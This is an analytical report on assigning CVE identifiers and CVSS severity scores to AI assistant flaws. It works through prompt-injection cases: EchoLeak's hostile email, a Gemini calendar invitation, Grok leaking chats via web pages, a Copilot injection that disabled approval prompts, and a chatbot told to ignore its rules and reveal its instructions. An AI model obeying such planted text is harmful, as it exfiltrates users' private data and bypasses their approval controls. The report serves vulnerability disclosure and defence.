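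OpenAI does assign IDs to software on users' computers. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-11326* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's record for a flaw in Atlas, its web browser. Atlas gave pages on OpenAI's sites access to privileged functions, so an attacker could use a cross-site scripting flaw in OpenAI's forum to reach a user's browsing history. The record lists Atlas as the affected product and includes the version users should install. It mentions the forum flaw, which OpenAI could fix on its servers, only as part of the attack.

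Some flaws in OpenAI's hosted products do have CVE IDs. CVELogic's *openai CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List* includes one for Operator, an AI agent that uses websites for people, and one for ChatGPT displaying a type of image file as live content. Both IDs predate the November 2025 policy, and OpenAI may not have assigned them. They still show that CVE can cover a hosted assistant with no version number that customers can see.

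### A calendar invitation, a web page and a permission

In January 2026, the security company Miggo described a way to steal private meeting details through Google's Gemini assistant. According to The Hacker News, the attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the victim asked Gemini an ordinary question about her schedule, it read the invitation, summarised her meetings for a particular day and wrote the summary into a new calendar event, while giving her a harmless answer. In many companies' calendars, the attacker could see the new event.

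Google repaired the flaw after Miggo reported it. The Hacker News mentions no CVE ID, severity score or message from Google to customers, though these may exist. Google's promise to assign IDs applied to Google Cloud and may not cover Gemini's access to a person's calendar. Under the first recommendation in rule 4.2.2, the flaw has a good case for an ID, because Miggo had published evidence that it gave strangers access to private data.

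A notice would also have helped customers. The attack left behind a calendar event that the victim had not created, and a fix on Google's servers would not necessarily remove it. An administrator who knew what to look for could have searched for such events and worked out which meetings had leaked.

The case for telling users was even stronger with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. A researcher at the security company Adversa found that a web page could make Grok send a user's chats and other personal data to an attacker. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that Musk's company was notified in June 2026, but Grok was still leaking data when Ars Technica reported the attack in August. The SC Media article mentions no CVE ID, score or advice from the vendor.

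Both grounds in rule 4.2.2.2 seem to apply here, because the potential harm was significant and users could protect themselves by not asking Grok to summarise unfamiliar pages. The flaw was public by August, so any CNA responsible for Grok would have had 72 hours to respond to a request. If the vendor were not a CNA, the researcher could have asked MITRE for an identifier. MITRE accepts requests from people who find flaws when the supplier is unwilling to make the request.

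Researchers at XM Cyber found that someone with minimal permissions on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI applications, could take control of a much more powerful service account. This could expose all of an assistant's chat sessions and stored memories. Google rejected the report because it considered the services to be "working as intended", according to The Hacker News. The attack only exploited permissions, but an assistant's maker could give the same answer to a report of prompt injection through a hostile email.

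The Hacker News doesn't list a CVE ID for this one either, but its coverage, which came from the publicity around the research, advises companies to review which accounts have the Viewer role. Customers who relied only on CVE records would have had no reason to check those accounts, yet they would have received notices about Microsoft cloud flaws that they could do nothing about. The difference comes from the vendors' decisions about what counts as a vulnerability, and has little to do with how much customers could do about each problem.

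Smaller vendors' hosted products can also get IDs. The same article lists four for The Librarian, an AI personal assistant whose flaws exposed the vendor's administrator console, cloud environment and system prompt. The flaws were in the vendor's own infrastructure, so users probably had no fix to install.

Researchers sometimes publish a severity score themselves, as the finders of ForcedLeak, a flaw in a Salesforce product, did in 2025. This can help customers who read the research, but it won't reach those whose security tools take scores from CVE records. The finder may also benefit from a high score. A register such as AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, can accept a flaw that has no CVE ID, which at least gives people something to cite. But a vendor's customers are less likely to see the flaw there, because their scanners and procedures mostly depend on CVE.

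### Is an ID useful if customers have nothing to install?

Vendors have a reasonable case against more IDs. Security teams already have too many alerts, and those about flaws that no longer exist take time away from flaws the teams could fix. The CVE Program had published more than 67,000 records in 2026 by 18 September, according to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026), and one forecast put the year's total at about 96,000. Participants at the CVE Program's July forum on AI emphasised that more vulnerabilities do not automatically mean greater risk.

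AI assistants could make this worse. If a vendor adjusts its model every week to resist newly discovered attacks, it might have to publish a record for each adjustment, and customers could not act on any of those records.

Better filtering would solve much of this problem. Microsoft acknowledged in 2024 that some customers would not want to spend time on these records, and let them filter its security guide by whether they needed to act. The vendor still publishes the information, so customers can find it later if they need it for an investigation.

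Customers may also have work to do after the vendor has finished. Security Point Break (2026), a security blog, makes this argument about eight Microsoft cloud flaws from May 2026. Microsoft had patched the platform, but customers were still responsible for their settings, for the data they exposed and for the damage that the next flaw in the same service could do. For an AI assistant, this work might include three tasks:

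- The customer can search its logs for signs of an attack before the repair. It needs the dates on which the service was vulnerable and a description of what an attack would look like.

- It can reconsider what the assistant may read. If a hostile email could reach every document that an employee could open, the company might exclude its legal files even after the vendor has repaired that particular route.

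- It can compare suppliers. A buyer who is choosing between two assistants would want to know how often each has leaked data and how quickly the vendor responded.

Comparing vendors is the least reliable of these. A vendor with twenty IDs may have a worse product than a vendor with none, or it may be more open about its flaws. As long as Microsoft and OpenAI follow different policies for hosted services, the number of records mostly reflects those policies, and a buyer who preferred the lower number would reward vendors for disclosing less.

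A vendor could also give customers the dates and warning signs in an ordinary bulletin with no CVE ID. Google did this for Looker Studio, though with less detail. An ID lets the vendor, the researcher and the customer be sure they mean the same flaw, and its record reaches people who would never read the bulletin. But the record is of little use if the vendor writes only that it has fixed an information leak and that customers need do nothing. The case for IDs is therefore strongest for serious leaks where the vendor also publishes enough detail for customers to investigate.

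### AI developers as CNAs

In April 2026, CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik said that AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE Program, according to *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). OpenAI was already a CNA. *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became one on 28 July. Anthropic's scope covers software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes.

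Anthropic's CNA scope includes services, so it could cover a prompt injection in the hosted Claude assistant. But the scope only determines who first decides whether to assign an ID. OpenAI's scope also includes services, and OpenAI generally assigns no IDs for flaws on its servers. When an AI company becomes a CNA, it gets to decide first on reports that a researcher might previously have taken straight to MITRE.

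Vendors are well placed to assign identifiers because they know the code, can confirm a flaw and can connect it to the affected versions. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, makes these points in *Flock can now issue CVEs for its own products* (Kapko, 2026). Another researcher, Zach Edwards, objects that CNAs are "essentially grading their own homework". Moussouris also warns that because the vendor writes the description and often sets the severity score, an immature one may misrepresent a flaw, either through ignorance or to play it down.

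Flock, the surveillance camera maker in Kapko's article, has a similar conflict of interest. It dismissed several flaws in its products as not material because an attacker would need physical access to the device. Moussouris pointed out that the cameras are on poles in public streets. An AI vendor could likewise dismiss a leak because the attacker has to get text in front of the assistant, even though anyone can email the user.

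Much of the recent interest in AI companies as CNAs concerns flaws that their models find in other people's software. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 such findings to the software's maintainers by 2 November, some of which might be false positives. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which runs for six months at first, lets AI companies assign IDs to such flaws. If the supplier isn't a CNA, the AI company can assign an ID after 72 hours unless another CNA already has.

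Pilot participants must not assign an ID for a product whose supplier is itself a CNA, so they cannot use the pilot to bypass a reluctant AI vendor. If Anthropic found a prompt injection in ChatGPT, it would have to report it to OpenAI and, if OpenAI refused, use the same procedures as any other researcher. In August, the CVE Program's Board confirmed that the pilot operates within the existing rules and scopes.

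A separate group within the program is testing a "dibs" system to assign IDs faster to flaws that are already public, according to the CVE Program. This could help researchers such as the one who reported the Grok leak, if a CNA could quickly claim the case when the vendor does not respond. It would not help if the vendor fixed a leak it had found itself and never disclosed it, because nobody outside the company would know about it.

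## What score does CVSS give an indirect prompt injection?

The same indirect prompt injection can get different CVSS scores, because analysts can defend different ratings for it. Microsoft scored EchoLeak, the email attack on its Copilot assistant, at 9.3 out of 10, and the NVD scored it at 7.5. An analyst who read the guidance differently could score it at 5.3. Everyone uses the same formula, so the differences come entirely from the ratings they enter.

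### The CVSS 3.1 ratings and formula

FIRST, a non-profit that supports security incident response teams, owns and manages CVSS. Under its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*, an analyst rates a vulnerability on eight base metrics. These describe the vulnerability itself and should not change over time or between customers. Each metric except Scope has a number for each possible rating.

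| Metric | What the analyst rates | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How remote the attacker can be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (Low 0.68 and High 0.5 if Scope is Changed) |
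| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person must take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm reaches something under a different security authority | Unchanged or Changed |
| Confidentiality (C), Integrity (I), Availability (A) | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

The formula first combines the three losses into an impact sub-score (ISS). It then computes impact and exploitability separately and adds them:

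```
ISS = 1 - (1 - C) × (1 - I) × (1 - A)

Impact, Scope Unchanged = 6.42 × ISS
Impact, Scope Changed   = 7.52 × (ISS - 0.029) - 3.25 × (ISS - 0.02)^15

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Score, Scope Unchanged = Impact + Exploitability
Score, Scope Changed   = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability)
```

The result is capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place, so 6.43 becomes 6.5. If the impact is zero, the score is zero, however easy the attack is. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are "medium", 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", and 9.0 or above are "critical".

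FIRST's CVSS group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced those levels, so the constants are not measured probabilities.

### EchoLeak at 9.3 and at 7.5

GCVE reproduces both published vectors for EchoLeak. They share the first four ratings, `AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N`, and differ in the rest:

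- Microsoft's vector ends with `S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N`.
- The NVD's vector ends with `S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N`.

Microsoft and the NVD both rate the attack as coming over the network, with low complexity and no need for privileges or user interaction. Both therefore get an exploitability of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887.

Microsoft and the NVD disagree about the harm. Microsoft rated confidentiality High and integrity Low, so the ISS is 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 = 0.657. With Scope Changed, the impact is 4.717, and the score is 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.293, which rounds up to 9.3. The NVD counted only the loss of confidentiality and left Scope Unchanged, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595. Adding the same 3.887 gives 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5.

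The Scope rating accounts for 1.1 points of the gap and the integrity rating for 0.7. Microsoft's record doesn't explain either choice. Microsoft may have counted the false answer that the employee saw as an integrity loss, since it contained the attacker's image and concealed the email's role. FIRST defines integrity as the trustworthiness of information, so its Low rating is reasonable. The NVD's rating is also reasonable if integrity refers to the company's stored files and messages, which the attack did not alter.

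Analysts could also dispute two of the ratings on which Microsoft and the NVD agreed. The employee had to ask Copilot a question, so an analyst might rate user interaction as Required, which lowers exploitability to 2.835. If the analyst also rates attack complexity as High, exploitability falls to 1.620. The table shows the resulting scores.

| Ratings | Microsoft's view of the harm | NVD's view of the harm |
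|---|---|---|
| As published | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| User interaction Required | 1.08 × (4.717 + 2.835) → 8.2 | 3.595 + 2.835 → 6.5 |
| Complexity High | 1.08 × (4.717 + 2.221) → 7.5 | 3.595 + 2.221 → 5.9 |
| Both changes | 1.08 × (4.717 + 1.620) → 6.9 | 3.595 + 1.620 → 5.3 |

The scores range over four points, from critical to medium, although nobody disputes what the researchers did. The CVSS formula is a minor source of error by comparison. A draft of NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation* compared the formula's scores with those of the closest scoring systems that fully matched the recorded expert opinions. The average difference was 0.13 points and the largest was 0.40.

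Microsoft's full vector also contains three temporal ratings, which can lower the score depending on the state of exploits, fixes and reports. Microsoft chose an unproven exploit (0.91), an official fix (0.95) and a confirmed report (1), which gives 9.3 × 0.91 × 0.95, or 8.1 after rounding up. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists the same vector and scores for the later leak in Microsoft's Copilot. "Unproven" means that no exploit code is available or that the exploit is theoretical. That is an odd rating for EchoLeak, since the researchers had built a working attack, but "proof of concept" would raise the temporal score only to 8.4.

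### What version 4.0 changes

*Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, FIRST's summary of the newer standard, lists three changes to the base metrics that matter for prompt injection:

- A new metric, Attack Requirements (AT), records whether the attack depends on particular conditions in the target. Attack Complexity now mainly covers the work of getting past defences.

- User interaction can be None, Passive or Active.

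- Scope is gone. The analyst rates confidentiality, integrity and availability once for the vulnerable system (VC, VI, VA) and again for any subsequent systems (SC, SI, SA), meaning other systems that the attack harms.

FIRST also replaced the equation with a lookup table in version 4.0. The possible vectors are sorted into 270 groups, which experts ranked by severity. A calculator uses the analyst's ratings to find the group, looks up its score and adjusts that score for the vector's position within the group. A 4.0 score is hard to work out by hand, and some changes to the ratings don't change it.

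Two records that CIRCL reproduces show this. CVE-2026-123653 is the flaw in DeepSeek-Reasonix, the coding agent that could load a stranger's instruction file. VulDB rated the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability all Low, which gives a score of 6.3 under version 3.1. CVE-2026-126767 is a flaw in REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree, whose chat assistant could reveal its system prompt. The CNA, VulnCheck, rated the loss of confidentiality Low and the other two None, which gives 4.3 under version 3.1. Under version 4.0, both flaws score 5.3 because their vectors are in the same group, so a possible change to a developer's files gets the same score as the disclosure of a chatbot's instructions.

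The DeepSeek-Reasonix vector also contains `E:P`, a threat rating which means that a proof-of-concept exploit exists. The published 5.3 is only the base score, which assumes the highest severity for any threat rating the analyst has not supplied (FIRST, 2023). Including `E:P` would therefore reduce the score.

Neither Microsoft nor the NVD has published a 4.0 score for EchoLeak. If an analyst carries over the NVD's ratings and assigns all the harm to the vulnerable system, the score is 8.7 without user interaction and 7.1 with passive interaction. Comparing a 4.0 score for one assistant with a 3.1 score for another is therefore unsafe.

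### Is asking the assistant a question "user interaction"?

The attacker who sent the EchoLeak email could not steal anything until the employee used Copilot. FIRST says the User Interaction metric in CVSS 3.1 separates flaws that can be exploited "solely at the will of the attacker" from those that need another user, or a process started by a user, to participate. By that definition, Required is the better rating, and 8.2 or 6.5 is a better score than the published ones.

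The case for scoring User Interaction as None is that the employee did nothing unusual. She didn't open the email, click a link or approve a request. She asked the assistant an ordinary question, and its users do that every day, so an attacker can almost count on it. But FIRST's definition depends on whether a user has to act, not on how likely or careless the action is.

NVD analysts have taken the stricter view elsewhere. *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (NVD, 2025) compares the NVD's ratings with those of HiddenLayer, an AI security company that is also a CNA. For CVE-2024-24594, HiddenLayer rated User Interaction as None and the NVD rated it as Required, citing browsing, clicking a link or handling a file. An analyst could distinguish those actions from asking an assistant a question, but the employee still has to do something.

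Passive interaction in version 4.0 suits EchoLeak much better. *All You Need Is Exploit Maturity*, a review of the 4.0 preview by the security company Finite State, describes Active interaction as a deliberate act involving the attacker's material, such as enabling macros in a document. Training and warnings can help users avoid it. Passive interaction covers activity a user could not recognise as part of an attack. The Eclipse Foundation similarly describes it as involuntary action.

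CNAs still have to decide which kind of user interaction applies. VulnCheck chose Passive for Vibe-Trading, an agent that could follow instructions planted in a web page. Amazon chose Active for CVE-2026-115415, the Strands flaw in which a crafted prompt turned off the masking of secrets. Active makes sense if the user pasted in the prompt, but less sense if the agent found it in a document. The record describes the prompt only as "a crafted prompt", so readers can't tell how it reached the agent.

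If an assistant reads every new email and acts on it without anyone asking, User Interaction is None under either version of CVSS. The same hostile email could therefore deserve a higher score against a company that has turned on automatic processing than against one that has not. FIRST tells analysts to assume a vulnerable configuration when an attack needs one, so a vendor that offers the automatic mode should score the flaw with that mode on.

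### Is a hostile file a local or a network attack?

Suppose a developer downloads a project from the internet and opens it in a coding tool. Hidden instructions in one of the project's files cause the tool's AI agent to run a command. FIRST's guidance points to an Attack Vector of Local, even though the attacker may be remote.

Under version 3.1, Network means that the attacker can reach the vulnerable component through the component's network connection. Local covers a component without such a connection when the attacker relies on someone else to act, for example by tricking them into opening a malicious document. A hostile project is similar to a malicious document because it arrives over the internet but is opened by the developer's own program.

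Microsoft took this view of CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot that it fixed in August 2025. Planted text could make the coding assistant change the editor's settings so that it stopped asking for approval, and the assistant could then run the attacker's commands. Microsoft rated the attack Local, with user interaction Required and all three losses High:

- Local: 5.873 + (8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62) = 7.708, which rounds up to 7.8.
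- Network: 5.873 + (8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62) = 8.708, which rounds up to 8.8.

VulDB chose Network as the attack vector for DeepSeek-Reasonix, even though the instruction file arrives in a project that the user opens on her own computer. With Local, the CVSS 3.1 score would fall from 6.3 to 5.3. VulDB says an attacker can start the attack remotely, but that is true of nearly any malicious document sent by email, and FIRST defines Network more narrowly.

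The attack vector changes if the agent collects the hostile text itself. Vibe-Trading had a tool that fetched web addresses, and LangAlpha retrieved web content, so an attacker could publish a page and wait for the agent to read it over the network. VulnCheck rated the attack vector for both flaws as Network, which seems right. EchoLeak is even simpler to rate, because Copilot was a hosted service that processed incoming email.

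Some coding tools read both local files and web pages, such as discussions on a project's website. If a hostile instruction works in either place, FIRST's guidance to consider the reasonable worst case supports choosing Network. A vendor that knows about only the local route could correctly choose Local for the flaw it describes.

### Whose privileges count?

Privileges Required refers only to the attacker's access before the attack. The EchoLeak attacker needed no account at the company, so the rating is None, regardless of the targeted employee's access. FIRST gives the same advice for flaws that rely on social engineering, including one that an attacker exploits by getting someone to open a file in a PDF reader.

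GitLab's CVE-2026-96893 shows when privileges should be rated Low instead of None. According to the record, a logged-in user could insert text into an AI agent's instructions and might cause commands to run under other users' names. GitLab rated privileges Low because the attacker needed an account, and it rated user interaction Required, which gave a score of 7.3. If someone could have planted the same text in a public project without logging in, privileges would have been None and the score 8.1.

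The harm rating depends partly on the victim's permissions. An assistant that can read every contract in a company can leak more sensitive data than one that can read only public documents. The vendor does not know what each customer has connected to the assistant, so it has to score a reasonable worst case. A customer can then use environmental metrics to adjust the base score to its own circumstances.

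A company whose Copilot could reach only routine material might reduce EchoLeak's confidentiality loss to Low, which would lower the NVD's score from 7.5 to 5.3. A law firm for which a leak would be catastrophic could instead set its confidentiality requirement to High, which multiplies the weight of that loss by 1.5 and would raise the score to 9.3. Both would be using CVSS as FIRST intended, and they would learn more from these adjusted scores than from the argument between Microsoft and the NVD.

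The case for rating EchoLeak's confidentiality loss High is stronger than the case for rating it Low for everyone. FIRST allows High for a partial disclosure if the information causes direct, serious harm, as a password or a draft merger agreement would, and the model selected the most sensitive material in the prompt. The case for Low is that FIRST uses it when the attacker cannot control what information he obtains, and the EchoLeak email could steal only what Copilot had retrieved to answer the employee's question.

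For a direct injection, the scorer also needs to check what the attacker gained, because FIRST counts only that gain. If an employee gets an assistant to show her a file that she could already open, her access has not increased, however she worded the request. The confidentiality, integrity and availability impacts are all None, so the score is 0.

The REMS flaw is close to this limit. A logged-in user could ask the assistant to ignore its rules and print its hidden instructions. VulnCheck's ratings give 1.412 for impact and 2.835 for exploitability, which add up to 4.248 and round up to 4.3. The score is defensible if the instructions were private and the user had no right to see them. VulnCheck adds that the instructions could help someone write further attacks, but FIRST limits the rating to the outcome most directly and predictably associated with the attack. If the instructions included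 a database password, confidentiality could rise to High and the score to 6.5. A score of 0 would be easier to defend if they only gave advice about tone.

### Is the model a separate security authority?

The Scope rating depends on what FIRST calls a security authority, a mechanism that defines and enforces who can access what. Examples include an operating system and a sandbox, which confines a program to a restricted area. Scope changes if a flaw in a component under one authority harms a component under another.

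A language model is a poor candidate for what CVSS calls a security authority, because it cannot reliably enforce an order to keep files private. When it follows instructions in a stranger's email, it bypasses no access control inside the model, because none existed. Scoring Scope as Changed merely because the attack passed through a model would stretch the definition.

Microsoft could also justify Changed by arguing that the theft reached beyond Copilot's scope. On this view, the vulnerable component is Copilot as a whole, and the harmed components are the mailbox and the document store, which have their own access controls. FIRST treats a database as part of an application's scope if only that application uses it, but employees also use their mailboxes and document stores without Copilot.

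The NVD could reply that the same Microsoft account system controls the employee's access to Copilot, her mailbox and her documents, and that Copilot read only what she was allowed to read. If one authority manages all three, Scope is Unchanged. EchoLeak is publicly described only as letting an attacker disclose information over a network, so an outside analyst has no reason to assume a second authority. In one of the HiddenLayer cases, NVD analysts explained their rating by saying they had identified no security boundary that the attack crossed.

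FIRST also gives a more intuitive explanation, which adds some confusion. Under it, Scope changes whenever the harm breaches a "security/trust boundary" and reaches components outside the original scope. Every indirect prompt injection crosses a trust boundary in the ordinary sense, because a stranger's text influences work done for someone else. If that were enough, all such flaws would be scored Changed. But VulnCheck, Amazon and GitLab chose Unchanged for the flaws in Vibe-Trading, Strands and GitLab's agent. Microsoft's choice of Changed for EchoLeak is unusual among these records, although the products differ.

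Other vendors had similar trouble with conventional software. According to a post on Vulners, FIRST retired Scope because people were unclear about how to use it and product vendors scored vulnerabilities inconsistently. Version 4.0 gives analysts the more concrete task of identifying which system has the flaw and which other systems the attack harms. For EchoLeak, an analyst could record the stolen email as harm to the vulnerable system if they treat Microsoft 365 as one system, or as harm to subsequent systems if they treat Copilot and the mailbox as separate. The analyst still has to decide where one system ends and another begins, but readers can see that decision in the vector.

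### Where does an attack that works one time in ten go?

Suppose a researcher sends the same hostile email to an AI office assistant a hundred times, and the assistant leaks files ten times. Neither version of CVSS has a metric for this 10% attack success rate, so she has to translate it into something else.

Attack Complexity is the obvious metric to use under version 3.1. FIRST says it is Low when an attacker can expect "repeatable success", and High when the attacker cannot succeed at will and has to invest measurable effort in preparing or carrying out the attack. One of FIRST's examples of High is an attacker who has to repeat an exploit to win a race condition. High is therefore reasonable for an attacker who has to keep sending an email until the model obeys.

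But an attacker can send many emails. If each had an independent 10% chance of success, 22 emails would give him a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90). He could send them to 22 employees in one minute, and most analysts would not call that much effort. On this argument, Low is also a reasonable rating for Attack Complexity, because the attack is repeatable as a campaign even though a single email usually fails.

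The calculation probably overstates the attacker's chances, because attempts with the same wording on the same model are unlikely to be independent, and a mail filter might block the rest after the first few. The researcher's figure may also apply only to her test mailbox and the model version she used. Even with a reliable figure, an analyst wouldn't know where to draw the line between Low and High, because FIRST gives no percentage.

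For a leak with the NVD's other EchoLeak ratings, scoring Attack Complexity as High instead of Low lowers the score from 7.5 to 5.9. With High, the score is the same whether the attack works on 60% of attempts or 1%. A vendor that improved its model to cut the rate from 60% to 1% would therefore see no change if its analyst had already chosen High. If the analyst had chosen Low, the improvement could lower the score by 1.6 points, but so could a much smaller one.

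Version 4.0 moves the problem to the Attack Requirements metric. Debricked's *The CVSS score gets updated to CVSS v4.0* explains that this metric includes conditions that may force the attacker to launch an attack several times, even though they were not intended as a defence. A model's variability seems to be one such condition. But the metric's only values are None and Present, so it cannot distinguish an attack that succeeds one time in ten from one that succeeds one time in a thousand either.

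VulnCheck's ratings of two products suggest how much these choices can matter. In both veans and Vibe-Trading, planted text could lead an agent to run commands. For the flaw in veans, which copied project text into a coding agent's instructions, VulnCheck rated attack complexity high under both CVSS versions and marked the 4.0 attack requirements Present. For Vibe-Trading, it rated attack complexity low and listed no attack requirements. Veans scored 3.7 under version 3.1 and 2.1 under version 4.0, while Vibe-Trading scored 8.8 and 8.7.

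Complexity explains only part of that gap. The veans attacker needed write access to the project, and VulnCheck rated the losses Low or None. Vibe-Trading ran commands as root, the most powerful account on the computer. If the veans losses had all been rated High, its CVSS 3.1 score would have been 7.1, even with complexity still High. Neither record includes a success rate, so readers cannot tell whether the model's reliability influenced the complexity ratings.

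EchoLeak had to get past a classifier, a link filter and a list of approved domains, and FIRST lists overcoming advanced exploit mitigations as a reason to rate Attack Complexity High. But FIRST also tells analysts to assume that the attacker already knows the target's default defences. Once the researchers had found wording and a link format that worked, another attacker could reuse them against any company with the same version of Copilot. Low is therefore the better rating if the finished email worked reliably, and High if the classifier or the model often stopped it.

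Exploit maturity, a temporal rating in version 3.1, comes closest to describing reliability. A "functional" exploit works in most situations where the vulnerability exists, while a "proof of concept" may not work in all situations and might need substantial changes. The one-in-ten email would probably be a proof of concept, with a multiplier of 0.94. But the rating also depends on whether exploit code is public and whether attackers are using it, so a vendor could choose "unproven" for a private attack that worked every time.

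A CVSS base score is supposed to stay constant, but a vendor can replace the model behind an assistant overnight, and the same malicious email might then work half the time or never. The score can therefore describe only the version that the analyst tested. A conventional program does not become easier to attack until someone changes its code or finds a better exploit.

CVE records have room for the missing information. The CVE Program suggests that AI companies in its pilot record the conditions for an attack in the "configurations" field or in the "scenarios" attached to a score. A CNA could write there that an attack succeeded in ten of a hundred attempts on a named model. The scenario in Microsoft's EchoLeak record contains only the word "GENERAL".

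### Severity, risk and ordinary harm

Supporters of CVSS can reply that the score shouldn't include an attack's success rate. CVSS measures severity, meaning how bad a vulnerability is compared with others. Risk also depends on how likely an attack is, how many people use the product and what a company would lose. FIRST says that CVSS excludes the number of customers and monetary losses, and tells users to combine the score with other information. The CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes base scores as worst-case severity and strongly recommends adding threat and environmental ratings.

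Microsoft gave both Copilot leaks a base score of 9.3. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. STAR Labs gave an EPSS estimate of 0.5% for the later leak, while GCVE listed 7.2% for EchoLeak in November 2026. The estimates have different dates and are a poor guide to the present danger to customers, since Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak on its servers more than a year before the November figure. Still, they show why a company should not read 9.3 as a forecast of exploitation.

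This reply is right about customers' priorities, but it doesn't fully settle how the success rate should affect the score. The CVSS base score already includes ease of attack, so a race condition that succeeds occasionally can score lower than a flaw that works every time. Reliability should count for language models too, and analysts need to know how to score it.

CVSS works well once the attack has led to familiar harm. Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha both let planted text run commands on a computer without a person's approval. VulnCheck gave both the same ratings, which produced scores of 8.8 under version 3.1 and 8.7 under version 4.0. It did not need a metric for how readily the model follows planted instructions, because an attacker who can run commands can read, change and delete data. Amazon could rate the theft of passwords from Strands as a High loss of confidentiality without deciding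 why the model followed the prompt.

The scores are less useful when the harm is vague. The DeepSeek-Reasonix record describes the flaw only as improper neutralisation of a prompt. It links to a demonstration whose file name refers to command execution, but VulDB rated all three losses Low. If the agent could run any command the user could, High ratings would be more appropriate and would raise the score from 6.3 to 8.8. If the tool confined the commands or asked the user first, Low might be correct.

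Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied CVSS and three other established methods to 56 attacks on language models and found little variation in the scores. This makes the methods less useful for ranking attack techniques, but a CNA only has to score what one attack can do in one product. For that purpose, it is more useful to know that the assistant can send any file to any address without approval than to know in detail what wording made the model do it.

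## Would a severity method designed for AI do better?

No alternative is good enough to replace CVSS yet. OWASP has a scoring system for AI agents, Microsoft has a severity table for flaws in its AI products, and SSVC uses a decision tree to produce a recommended action instead of a score. Each can capture something CVSS misses, such as whether an assistant acts without approval. But analysts still have to make difficult judgements, and there is no good evidence that they would agree with each other more often than they do when using CVSS.

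One case is enough to compare the methods. An employee asks her AI office assistant to summarize her inbox, and a stranger's email there makes it send out her confidential files. The assistant doesn't ask for approval, and a researcher has shown that the attack works. As with EchoLeak, counting only the loss of confidentiality gives a CVSS 4.0 score of 7.1 if user interaction is rated passive and 8.7 if it is rated none.

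### How much do existing scores vary?

The main evidence against the existing methods is the December 2024 study of 56 attacks on language models. Mansour Bahar and Wazan collected eight attacks in each of seven categories, including prompt injection, jailbreaks and the theft of a model. They had three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) rate every attack, then averaged the ratings and checked the reasoning themselves. Besides CVSS and SSVC, they used two other methods:

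- DREAD is the average of five ratings out of ten, such as how much damage an attack does and how easily someone can reproduce it.

- OWASP Risk Rating combines 15 ratings into a likelihood and an impact. These include the attacker's motivation and the harm to the victim's reputation.

The eight "white-box" jailbreaks, in which the attacker can inspect the model's internals, show why the scores varied so little. All eight have the same ratings for five of the eight CVSS metrics: attack vector, scope, confidentiality, integrity and availability. Their CVSS scores range from 6.9 to 8.5, and their DREAD scores from 5.8 to 7.8. SSVC puts six of them in its most urgent category.

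Some of this similarity is reasonable, since eight ways to jailbreak a model over a network should get the same attack vector rating. The study also rated techniques from research papers, not flaws in particular products, so the low variation is weak evidence about how well CVSS would rank flaws in real assistants.

The method also affected the results. When GPT-4o gave two attacks identical OWASP ratings, the researchers asked it for "objective and distinct evaluations", and it changed three of the ratings. This request risked adding to the variation the study was measuring. Averaging three raters reduces variation, because it pulls extreme ratings towards the middle.

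Mansour Bahar and Wazan also made arithmetic errors. They list CVSS vectors for 16 jailbreaks, and four of the scores don't follow from their vectors. Two scores of 7.2 should be 5.8, one of 5.4 should be 3.7, and one of 7.1 should be 7.5. With the correct scores, the eight "black-box" jailbreaks, in which the attacker can only send prompts, would range from 3.7 to 8.2 instead of 5.4 to 8.2. The study measured variation in the CVSS ratings themselves, so these errors may not affect its main statistics, but the published scores make CVSS look worse at distinguishing between attacks than it was.

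### Scoring the whole attack path

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) accept in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* that CVSS 3.1 scores vary too little when analysts score isolated attacks on language models. They keep CVSS but score the attacker's whole path to a goal. They model a healthcare assistant whose attacker might want to interfere with treatment, leak patient records or make the service unavailable.

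For each goal, they draw a tree of the steps that lead to it. They give each step the CVSS exploitability value of a similar flaw that already has a CVE ID. If the attacker can choose between steps, they use the value of the easiest one. If the attacker needs all of them, they use the value of the hardest. They count the harm only once, at the goal.

For the hostile email, the steps would be getting the text into the prompt and getting the model to follow it. This path scores 7.5 under CVSS 3.1 with the NVD's ratings for EchoLeak. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat a human approval step as a change in user interaction from None to Required, which would reduce the score to 6.5. The tree also shows where the approval step would interrupt other attacks, which helps a developer choose between defences.

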